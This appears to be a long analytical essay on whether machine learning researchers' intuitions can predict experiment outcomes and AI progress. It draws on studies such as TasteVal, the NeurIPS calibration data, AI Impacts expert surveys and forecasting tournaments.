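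The experts may have overrated the AI system's ideas because the proposals were detailed and fluent. Years of reading other people's proposals may have taught them that such a proposal usually comes from someone who has thought the problem through, but an AI system can produce the same fluency without the thought. The study doesn't test this explanation, though it is consistent with the overall rating falling by about 2.0 points for the AI ideas and by only 0.6 for the researchers' ideas.

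### Forecasts about one's own papers

Researchers regularly get clear feedback when conferences accept or reject their papers. In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, used these decisions to test authors' calibration. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) reports that authors gave 9,907 predictions of the chance that the conference would accept one of their papers. In the question, the organisers told them that NeurIPS had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. The median prediction was 70%, but the conference accepted 25.8% of the papers.

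When authors put the probability of acceptance at 35% or less, their predictions matched the actual acceptance rate quite well. Above 35%, where most predictions fell, a higher prediction did not mean a higher chance of acceptance. In more than 5% of responses, authors said that acceptance was certain.

Seniority helped only a little. Authors whom the conference had invited to oversee reviewers had an average Brier score of 0.33, and those it had invited as reviewers had 0.36, a difference that may be due to chance. The remaining authors did worse than both. Even the senior authors, who had seen far more decisions than most people and had made many themselves, would have done better to ignore what they knew about their own papers. Giving every paper the 21% stated in the question would have scored 0.19, and always saying 50% would have scored 0.25.

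Such a large error should be easy to notice. Fewer than ten submissions would usually be enough to tell a true acceptance rate of 26% from a claimed rate of 70%, by the same kind of test as for the researcher who is overconfident at 80%. Active researchers submit that many papers within a few years, so they get enough feedback. But they may blame each rejection on an unlucky choice of reviewers, and they are partly right. When the conference gave some papers to two independent committees, the committees disagreed about 23% of them. If both accepted about a quarter of the papers, nearly half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. Bad luck is therefore a plausible explanation for any single rejection, but it can't explain why an author is too optimistic year after year.

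Authors gave very poorly calibrated probabilities, but they were better at comparing their own papers. When the conference accepted only one of an author's two papers, it was the one the author considered the greater scientific contribution 66% of the time, which is respectable given how noisy the decisions are. This suggests asking researchers which of their projects is strongest and ignoring the probabilities they give.

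Acceptance is not the result of an experiment, and people have reasons to be hopeful about their own work that don't apply to a training run. Some authors may also have exaggerated their chances in case a reviewer saw their answers, although the organisers promised that reviewers wouldn't. Only about a quarter of the possible responses came in. Even so, thousands of machine learning researchers were forecasting a familiar event less than four months away, and most of the probabilities above 35% carried no information.

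### Knowing which questions one can answer

Poor accuracy matters less if researchers know which of their predictions are likely to be wrong, and there is evidence from the natural sciences that they do. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked experts to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, using 405 questions. Some questions offered a choice of answers, some asked for a number within a certain range, and some needed an explanation, so guessing would score below 50%. The experts were right about 20% of the time, and 15 AI models were right 14% to 26% of the time.

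The experts also rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time when they gave the lowest ratings and about 80% of the time when they gave the highest. The AI models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. If the experts had used only the two extreme ratings, an overall accuracy of 20% would mean they rated about one question in five as predictable. They could have advised a laboratory to skip some of those experiments and run the rest.

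This goes against Kahneman and Klein's view that people have no reliable inner signal to separate skilled intuitions from unskilled ones. The experts in Sehwag and colleagues' study clearly had some signal, but it may have come more from knowledge about the experiment than from a feeling of confidence. A chemist can know that a reaction follows a well-understood mechanism, or that nobody has worked out how a particular material behaves, without having any hunch about the answer. In most of Kahneman and Klein's examples, such as the interviews of officer candidates, people lack this kind of knowledge because no theory identifies which candidates are predictable.

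Machine learning researchers know that scaling laws make the loss of a larger model fairly predictable and that nobody has a comparable theory for whether a new training method will work. Nobody seems to have shown that they are more confident about loss than about new methods, though that would be natural. Wen and colleagues asked their experts for a choice and a reason, but not for a probability, so the experts may have been right about the few pairs they felt sure of. In the NeurIPS forecasts, however, authors who felt sure were no more likely to be right than those who gave 40%. They were judging their own papers, which is probably harder to do honestly than judging other people's experiments, as the natural scientists did.

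### Deciding what to run next

In most research, people can run an experiment, look at the result and decide what to try next, so they don't have to predict the result correctly the first time. The quality of these decisions is a large part of what the field calls research taste, which usually means skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results. TasteVal measures the last two. Jaffe and Sherburn gave eight research problems, such as choosing the training data for a language model, to 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations like OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each expert had 40 hours of computation on one powerful GPU. The experts wrote no code but described each experiment to an AI system, which ran it and reported the result. Twenty AI models worked under the same conditions. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

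The score is a compute multiplier, which compares how much computation two researchers need to reach the same result:

compute multiplier = compute the expert baseline needs / compute the other researcher needs

If the expert needs 40 GPU hours to reach a certain score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Because two attempts rarely end with the same score, Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker attempt's final score. The expert baseline on each problem is the best attempt by any expert who tried it, so it represents strong rather than average human performance.

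Until recently the experts were far ahead, needing only about 7% of the computation that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, used to reach its final score. By October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 had passed them, with a multiplier of 2.3 and an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The models also cost much less, at $282 per attempt for Opus 5.5 against $9,123 for an expert. Experts can be skilled even if a model has overtaken them, just as chess masters were still skilled after computers beat them.

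In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure noise, which is how much the score varied when only the random seed changed. They later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than this. Suppose the score has a standard deviation of half a point between identical runs, and a researcher tries ten useless changes once each. On average, the best of the ten will score about 0.77 points above the true score by luck. A researcher who has not measured the noise will probably keep that change and build on it. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

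The experts also usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 put several training runs into one experiment. The experts monitored their experiments more closely. All 24 asked questions about progress, with a median of 28 per attempt. About a third of the models' attempts included no questions, and the median among the others was four.

Measuring the noise first is a deliberate method, not an intuition, and a supervisor can teach it in an afternoon. It resembles Kahneman and Tversky's advice to compute sample sizes instead of guessing them. Some of what researchers gain from experience may likewise be knowledge of when their impressions are unreliable and what to do about it, rather than better impressions.

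TasteVal can't show how much of the experts' performance came from experience, because it had no group of novices for comparison. Its conditions also favoured learning, since every problem came with a score that the researcher could check after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of two AI models fell by about half, although with so few problems this could be chance. They did not test any experts without the score. Much of the research at AI companies has no such clear score, so researchers have to decide for themselves what counts as progress.

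Researchers did well in the two studies where they could act on results as they arrived, Anand and colleagues' study and TasteVal. Experts did much worse in the studies where they had to judge an idea or a paper in advance. This fits the view that acting on results and predicting them are partly separate skills. Someone who tunes a model needs a sensible starting point, the ability to notice when a run is going badly, and the patience to check whether a gain is real, but she doesn't need to know in advance which idea will win. If she guesses wrong, she loses one run and can use the result to correct her next guess. The experts who compared 45 pairs of methods could not correct their guesses in this way.

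The evidence for separate skills is indirect, since the studies also differ in many other ways. Tuning a small model is easier than comparing two published methods, and different people took part in each study. The two skills must also overlap somewhat, because a researcher who can predict a result does not need to run the experiment and can use the computation for something less certain. In one of TasteVal's variations, Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments. It often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing a result, and it used its computation about 1.4 times as efficiently, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.18. That interval includes 1, so there may have been no gain, and any gain may not have come from the predictions.

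The best-supported claim so far is that practice helps people tune models and run a sequence of experiments when they get a clear score after each one. There is little evidence that practice helps them predict from a description which of two plausible methods will win, or how effective an idea will be. A trial in which researchers predicted the result of each experiment before running it could show whether those who make the most progress are also the best predictors.

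## Why short-range skill may not carry over to forecasts over years

Premise 4 of the argument against researchers' intuition is that their skill with experiments does not help them predict what AI will be able to do years from now. No study seems to have measured both kinds of judgment in the same people over enough time to settle this, so most of the evidence is indirect and comes from the psychology of expertise and from surveys in which researchers predicted when human-level AI would arrive.

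### How confidence spreads from one task to another

Fractionated expertise, in which a professional is skilled at some tasks and not at others, is easy to miss in machine learning because researchers use the same words for both kinds of task. Suppose a researcher is deciding whether a sudden jump in the loss will correct itself. She has seen hundreds of such jumps, and she will know by the next day whether she was right. If a colleague then asks her whether AI agents will be able to run a laboratory by 2031, she thinks of the same models and failures, and an answer comes to mind just as easily, even though she may not learn whether it is right until 2031.

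On Kahneman's account, good feedback on the short-term task makes the researcher confident, and she carries that confidence over to the long-term one. Many of her predictions about training runs come true, and she correctly concludes that she understands how these models behave. She gets no sign that this understanding doesn't extend to the question about 2031. If her answer is wrong, she will find out in 2031, when she may no longer remember what she said.

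This account may not apply to every researcher, since weather forecasters and engineers tend to refuse questions outside their competence. But machine learning researchers face few consequences for a bad forecast about the 2030s, and journalists and survey organisers keep asking them for such long-range forecasts.

### An easier question in place of a hard one

People who don't know when machines will do every task better than humans may still feel that they know, because they have unknowingly answered an easier question. A researcher might naturally answer how fast work on her own problem is progressing, which she knows in detail.

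Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, are equally skilled. Ana trains robots to fold laundry. Her robot drops any shirt it hasn't seen before, and her last four large runs failed. Ben trains language models to prove theorems, and in two years his model has gone from solving 10% of a test set to solving 70%. Asked in a survey when human-level AI will arrive, Ana says 2080 and Ben says 2032. If they had swapped jobs, each might have given the other's date. Attribute substitution can therefore make a forecast too late as well as too early, so moving all researchers' dates in the same direction would not correct for it.

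Neither Ana nor Ben has considered how the rest of the work compares with their own. If human-level AI means that machines do every task better than people, it arrives only when they can do the last task better. Ben's success is weak evidence about that task unless his methods also work where no program can check the answer. Ana's failures are more relevant if folding laundry is one of the last tasks, but somebody else's discovery could solve her problem next year. Each should start from a typical date and move part of the way towards the date their own work suggests, as with Julie's grades.

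In a large group, the errors of people like Ana and people like Ben may partly cancel, so the group's average predicted date could be informative even if no individual's intuition is. The errors cancel poorly if researchers leave areas where nothing works, because the group then contains too many people like Ben, or if one famous success, such as ChatGPT, changes everyone's impression at once.

Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows how such a substitution might work. In 2016 Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Neural networks had recently become very good at classifying images, partly through his work. Ten years later, software helps to read many scans, but hospitals still train and employ radiologists, and American programmes offered a record number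 of training places in 2025. Besides reading scans, radiologists decide which ones a patient needs, discuss the findings with other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. In 2025 Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Hinton may have judged how quickly image classification was improving and used that to answer a question about a profession, though nobody else can know. People also repeat this forecast because it failed. He had worked on neural networks for decades while most of his field expected little from them, and that long-range judgment turned out to be right.

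### The dates researchers give

The largest body of evidence on researchers' long-range judgments comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed authors at leading machine learning venues four times. The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller, randomly chosen group instead answers a question about the full automation of labour, the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions concern what is feasible, not whether employers would use the machines.

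Each participant gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The survey team fits a smooth curve to each participant's three points, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the next two. AI Impacts ran the newest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

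| Survey | Researchers | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In 2023, researchers expected machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years after they could do every task better and more cheaply than people. This gap is strange because an occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to one question or the other, so the two groups should have held similar views on average.

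Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Half of the participants say how many years it will take until the chance of HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance that HLMI will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023 the people who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, and the people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in a similar survey from late 2019. In that survey, the people who gave years expected a wait about 43% shorter. The paper gives the difference as 57%, but its coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale, and e^(−0.57) is about 0.57, which means the wait was about 57% as long.

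AI Impacts also asked researchers in 2023 how long they had worked in their own area and how much of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. Someone who had worked on speech recognition for five years and thought it had covered a fifth of the distance in that time would expect the rest to take another 20 years at the same pace.

| What AI Impacts asked in 2023 | Years from 2023 |
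|---|---|
| HLMI, participant gives years | 17 |
| Human level in the participant's own area, at a constant pace (median) | 19 |
| HLMI, both forms combined | 24 |
| HLMI, participant gives probabilities | 34 |
| Full automation of labour, both forms combined | 93 |

The 19 years for researchers' own areas are close to the 24 for all tasks, as we would expect if many people answered the second question by thinking about the first. But someone who reasoned carefully from their own area to the whole field could also give two similar figures, and we can't distinguish these explanations using group averages. A better test would compare each person's two answers. If people substituted one question for the other, those whose areas had moved quickly should give earlier dates for HLMI. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could check this among participants who received both questions.

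AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends against reducing the results to the single year by which the chance of automating all tasks or occupations reaches 50%. It suggests reporting that researchers put this chance at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. That 55-year range is a fairer summary than one date, but it doesn't explain why the questions about tasks and occupations, which mean nearly the same thing, got such different answers.

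### Why the wording should not matter

If intuition is recognition, a skilled person retrieves an answer they have already learned, so the wording of a question should not change it much. A fire commander who knows the signs of a collapse will want to leave the building whether asked how long the floor will hold or how likely it is to hold for ten minutes. But a person who has not learned an answer has to put one together on the spot, and the numbers in the question are an obvious place to start.

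A researcher with no settled view of when HLMI will arrive might give conflicting forecasts depending on how the question is asked. Asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 40 years, he might say 10%, 25% and 60%, which puts the 50% point about 34 years away. Asked when the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, he might say in 5, 15 and 50 years, which puts the 50% point 15 years away. Both sets of answers sound cautious, and he has no feeling about the true date that would help him notice the conflict.

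*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* treats the effects of wording as evidence that the forecasts are inaccurate, even when averaged over many people. These effects clearly show that the forecasts are imprecise. If one form of a question gives 17 years and another gives 34, at least one answer is badly wrong, and we can't tell which from the survey. The effects are weaker evidence that researchers lack any skill at all, because both gaps have other possible explanations.

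People who gave probabilities for dates up to 40 years ahead often didn't have to name the year when the chance reaches 50%. If someone answers 5%, 10% and 20%, that year comes entirely from the curve fitted to those answers, so the fitting may explain part of the difference between 17 and 34 years. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates for particular tasks, including many that researchers expected within ten years. This suggests that researchers have a general difficulty expressing beliefs as probabilities, which could hide real knowledge. A researcher might reliably judge that AI will do accounting before surgery but have little idea how to turn that into a date.

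The gap between HLMI and full automation has other possible causes. Before the question on full automation, participants had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and predict when that would happen. Someone who has just predicted that nurses won't be replaced for another 80 years can hardly say that machines will do every job in 30. The HLMI question didn't include these steps, and only that question asked participants to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Portfolio reports that the survey team still doesn't know why the gap is so large.

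The order of the questions may be the best explanation, but it does little to make the forecasts more credible. If thinking about one difficult occupation moves the date by decades, most researchers had not considered difficult occupations when they answered about HLMI. The largest category of occupations they named was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and health care with 56. Researchers may be right that their own kind of work will be hard to automate, but they also know its difficulties much better than those of other jobs, and people tend to underestimate difficulties they have never faced.

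The survey team estimated that participants took a median of 16 minutes to complete the whole questionnaire, and only 7.6% of participants in 2023 said they had previously given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would arrive. The results are therefore a reasonable measure of researchers' intuition, but a poor measure of what they would conclude after a month of work on the question.

### Whether experience changes the answer

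If working in machine learning taught people when human-level AI will arrive, we would expect experienced researchers to give different dates from newcomers, unless the newcomers were already right on average. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, neither time in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on the date researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Among 289 researchers, Zhang and colleagues also found no significant effect of citations, years since a first degree, or working in industry rather than at a university.

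In the 2023 survey, however, people who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else did. The difference also appeared in 2016 and 2022. People seem unlikely to learn more about the future of AI from where they took a degree than from another decade of research. But the regional comparison included about 1,600 people and each comparison by experience only about 200, so AI Impacts could have missed a moderate effect of experience. Half of the participants had worked in their area for five years or less, so the survey also included few people with long careers.

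An older survey compared groups instead of individuals. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2050 among the most cited AI authors and 2040 among people who worked on AGI. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, so the difference doesn't show that either group knew more.

Disagreement among the most experienced people is more informative. Experts who have learned the same valid cues should give similar answers. Among the most cited authors, the standard deviation of the dates was 110 years. A few very distant dates can account for most of such a figure, but it is not evidence that success in research leads people to the same date. Researchers also don't seem very aware of the disagreement. Only 10% of those surveyed in 2023 thought they differed "a lot" from the typical AI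 researcher on the timing of HLMI, and 44% thought they differed "not much".

Reflection might help where experience doesn't, but the surveys provide little evidence on this. In 2023, respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave AI a median 9% chance of causing human extinction or a similar disaster, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. Thinking may have raised their estimates, or they may have thought about it more because they were already worried. The question is also about how AI will turn out, not when it will arrive.

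### The case that the skill does carry over

A defender of researchers' intuition can reply that the AI of 2031 will be the sum of many local improvements, and that researchers produce such improvements for a living. They may not know which projects will succeed, but an insurer doesn't know which houses will burn down either. Suppose that 100 projects each have an independent 30% chance of adding one unit of progress. The expected total is 30 units, with a standard deviation of

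√(100 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 4.6

A researcher who knows the success rate can therefore predict the total to within about nine units 95% of the time, even if she can't predict any single project. Experts did poorly when they had to choose the better of two methods, but on this view that result is only weak evidence of how well they can forecast the field.

Errors in forecasts for individual projects tend to cancel out in the total only if they are independent, and in practice many aren't. A new training method or a budget cut can change the chance of success for every project at once. If that chance could be 15% or 45%, the expected number of successes out of 100 projects could be 15 or 45, and adding more projects doesn't resolve which chance is right. Reasoning models seem to have changed the pace of progress across many projects in this way in 2024. Researchers also see an inflated success rate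 because failures often go unpublished. Finally, they have to translate the number of successes into model abilities, which are much harder to predict than the loss.

The surveys also give little sign that researchers derive their long-range dates from their forecasts for specific milestones. Zhang and colleagues asked the same people about HLMI and about milestones such as writing a bestselling novel or assembling any LEGO set. People who expected the milestones early did not expect HLMI significantly earlier, although a forecaster who added up local improvements should usually expect both sooner when those improvements come faster. Each person forecast only three milestones, so noise may have hidden a relationship, and the missing correlation also counts against the idea that general optimism determines both answers. AI Impacts found something similar between 2022 and 2023. The dates for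 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, while the date for HLMI moved 13 years and the date for full automation moved 48. A year is a bigger share of a short wait than of a long one, so the contrast is weaker than it looks, but something besides the task forecasts clearly affected the long-range dates.

Researchers can misjudge a single milestone even when it is close. In late 2019, researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues put even odds on AI beating professional testers at all Atari games by 2024. Five or six months later, DeepMind announced a system that beat the human benchmark on the full set. Someone working on that system would have known the milestone was closer, but most of the field had not seen its results.

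This suggests a narrower and more convincing case for transfer, limited to staff at leading AI companies who have trained several generations of large models. Unlike Ana and Ben, they have practised predicting the trend itself. They planned a larger model, predicted roughly how good it would be, and saw the result about a year later. They may also have learned things that can't be read off a chart, such as how often a problem that looked fatal was solved after a few months of work. Someone who has seen that happen repeatedly has a reason to doubt the next claim that progress is about to stop.

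Researchers have seen few generations of models. Suppose someone has worked on seven since 2019, and all seven kept to the trend. If each had a 35% chance of falling well below the trend, all seven would still keep to it about 5% of the time (0.65^7 ≈ 0.05). So seven successes don't quite rule out a failure rate that high. At that rate, the next five generations would have only a 12% chance of all keeping to the trend. Interviewing more staff at the same company doesn't help much, because they all watched the same few generations.

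The people with this experience are also a selected group. Many of them joined early because they believed that larger models would keep improving, and the company grew because they were right. Researchers who bet on other approaches now have less influence, and fewer people ask for their forecasts. If 1,000 people each answered five yes-or-no questions about the future of AI by tossing a coin, about 31 would get all five right, and they might well become known for their foresight. Luck is a less likely explanation for the believers in scaling, because they had fitted curves and published their reasons, but much of their success may then have come from the curves rather than from intuition.

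The surveys include too few of these staff to show whether they judge the future better. In 2023, the share of people from industry was 61% as large among participants as among non-participants. Portfolio reports that the newest survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists participant selection and the effects of wording among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

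Premise 4 is therefore a reasonable presumption about most machine learning researchers, though nobody has proved it. It is weaker for people who have repeatedly predicted and then trained the next generation of large models. Their expectations for the coming generation deserve real weight because they have practised predicting one generation ahead. Their forecasts deserve less weight with each further generation, because each generation depends on everything that happens before it and they have had fewer chances to learn how longer forecasts go wrong.

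## How researchers and generalist forecasters have scored on AI progress

Nobody can yet score forecasts about the 2030s, but enough shorter-term predictions about particular AI results have resolved to compare researchers with superforecasters. Both groups have mostly underestimated progress, and researchers were usually closer to the truth on AI questions that both answered.

### Researchers' milestones from 2016

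In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers also predicted when AI would be able to reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a high school essay and winning at poker. For each one, they estimated how many years it would take for the chance that AI could do it to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to.

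Levermore (2023) scored the median answers in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, by checking which milestones AI systems had publicly reached. The definition gave laboratories up to a year to do the work, so he used the probabilities researchers had given for five and a half years after the survey. He judged that 10 milestones had happened, when researchers had expected about 9, and calculated a Brier score of 0.21.

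His first version gave a score of 0.19. He then changed his mind about two milestones, deciding that AI had not beaten the best StarCraft players but could explain its moves in a game. Only the second change affected the score, because researchers had given the StarCraft milestone a 50% chance, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone is met.

Levermore rounded every probability to 10%, 50% or 90%, usually downwards. Grouping his results by these values shows what is behind the score:

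| Rounded forecast | Milestones | Number that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| 50% | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| 90% | 1 | 1 (100%) |

Overall, 31% of the milestones happened. Someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance would have scored 0.215, so researchers did about as well as a person who knew how many milestones would happen but had no idea which. In terms of calibration and discrimination, the score is

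0.215 + 0.018 − 0.021 ≈ 0.21

The calibration error of 0.018 and the discrimination of 0.021 nearly cancel, and about 70% of the discrimination comes from one milestone, winning at poker.

This comparison is harsh because nobody in 2016 knew the figure would be 31%, so getting the overall pace right was an achievement. If researchers had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, they would have scored about 0.26, and if they had expected them 1.5 times sooner, 0.29. Rounding also worsened their score, since a 40% forecast counted as 10%.

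There is less evidence that researchers knew which milestones would come first. When Levermore randomly reassigned the forecasts to other milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that researchers knew which areas would progress fastest. But he shuffled the forecasts only once. The average score over all possible shuffles of the rounded forecasts would be about 0.27, so the real forecasts beat chance by less than his one shuffle suggests.

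The score also depends on debatable judgments. Levermore gave a 90% interval of 7 to 15 for the number of milestones achieved. He decided that AI could not yet write a high school history essay that would get high marks, and counting that milestone as achieved would raise the score from 0.21 to 0.24. He also counted only public achievements, although the question was about what a laboratory could do if it tried. Researchers were 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players at Angry Birds within six years, and this forecast may have failed mainly because no leading laboratory made a serious attempt.

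In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compared dates instead of probabilities. He counted the essay milestone as achieved in 2023, the year of the researchers' median forecast. By his count, they predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and Angry Birds was the only one not achieved by the date they had given a 90% chance. He found this accuracy astonishing until he looked at the next survey.

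### The same questions in 2022

AI Impacts asked about the same 32 milestones again in summer 2022, this time surveying mostly different researchers. Alexander reports that nine milestones had come earlier than this group predicted and none had come later, but none could have come later because he was writing before any of the median dates had passed. Counting early and late milestones so soon after a survey will always make forecasters look too cautious.

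The probabilities are better evidence against the researchers, who had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. If their forecasts had been calibrated, we would expect at most about three such surprises among 32 milestones. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT achieved five of the nine, which researchers had expected to take four to ten years. Because one system achieved all five, this is closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones.

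Some of the other milestones had already happened. An AI system had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for this in 2022 was still 2027. Participants may have assumed that a survey would not ask about something already done, so they imagined a harder version of the task. But this doesn't explain the mistakes about ChatGPT, which did not exist yet. Many researchers probably didn't follow results outside their own area.

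Alexander suggests that researchers convert a task's difficulty into a number of years that hardly depends on when they make the forecast. If a moderately hard task always sounds five to ten years away, the same method may produce forecasts that look prescient if made in 2016 and foolish if made in 2022. Researchers would be judging how hard a task sounds instead of when someone will do it, a case of attribute substitution.

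The survey dates partly fit this explanation. Between 2016 and 2022, they moved later by a median of three years. They would have moved by six if researchers always predicted the same number of years ahead, and not at all if researchers had kept their original dates. Disappointing results in robotics or games could justify some of the delay, but the dates for several writing and question-answering tasks also moved later, just before ChatGPT achieved them.

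The 2022 group did worse over a few months than the 2016 group did over several years, so a short horizon alone doesn't make a forecast reliable. The later failure also makes the 2016 group's success look more like luck. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 group expected AI to reach the milestones and the order in which it did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that, as far as its authors know, the participants have no unusual skill at forecasting in general.

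### Domain experts against superforecasters

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters answered some of the same questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities the two groups gave to four results that came true. Those results include scores on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

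| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the results would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But they aren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores. If the outcomes all reflect the single fact that language models improved faster than expected, the factor is only about two to four.

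Only some of the experts among the 169 participants worked on AI, so the AI experts' lead also comes from a small group of people. Across all 38 resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The four AI results are a reason to expect AI experts to do better on similar questions, but they don't establish that AI experts will.

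The experts' lead may also come partly from a general tendency to expect technology to advance. On climate technology the superforecasters were closer:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

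Different experts answered the questions on AI and on climate, but both groups expected more progress than the superforecasters did. If optimists choose to work on a technology, experts would seem skilled in a field that advances quickly and biased in one that doesn't. To show that AI experts have real skill, we would also need AI questions on which they correctly predicted less progress than other people did.

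Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That improvement is more than five times the largest difference between groups, so asking many people helps a forecast more than choosing the right kind of expert.

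### Hallway guesses and written forecasts

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, made an early comparison of researchers and generalist forecasters in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). He had paid for forecasts of the best scores on MATH, MMLU and two other benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. The forecasts for June 2022 were poor. Forecasters had predicted 12.7% on MATH, and the best score was 50.3%.

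Before the tournament's results were known, Steinhardt assessed its forecasts using newer ones from Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone. He thought the Metaculus forecasts would be closer to the truth because they were made a year later. He used them to estimate how likely the 2024 scores were to exceed each group's 95th percentile, which should happen 5% of the time if a group is calibrated.

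| Benchmark | Chance of exceeding superforecasters' 95th percentile | Chance of exceeding AI experts' 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 25% | 15% |
| MMLU | 50% | 30% |

Both groups were overconfident by this standard, the superforecasters more so. The method assumes that Metaculus was right, but later results confirmed that the superforecasters had expected less progress on these benchmarks.

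Recent news may explain part of the gap. Steinhardt notes that the AI experts may have done better simply because they had heard in time about Minerva, a model that raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50% in July 2022. Many participants had not taken this result into account at the tournament's initial stage, when the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 score was 55%. This advantage comes from knowing a recent result rather than from intuition, and a superforecaster who reads the same paper has it too.

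In the first year, Steinhardt had the impression that AI experts, including himself, had underestimated progress even more than the paid forecasters. A year later, the experts seemed to do better than the superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes this as researchers improving their calibration. But Steinhardt was comparing casual hallway remarks with written probabilities from experts who had some incentive to be accurate, and the people were not necessarily the same. He thinks both the extra effort and the choice of participants helped.

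A hallway remark reflects intuition more directly than a tournament forecast, which usually involves checking recent results and thinking about what could change. Steinhardt also wrote his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasons. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both near the middle. Two results are too few to show that he is calibrated, but he did much better than in his casual judgments the year before.

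### Forecasts over one year

Around the beginning of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict where several measures would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI reports that 73% claimed some academic or professional experience in AI, though most of them had five years or less. Half the participants expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, far earlier than the typical researcher did.

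| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

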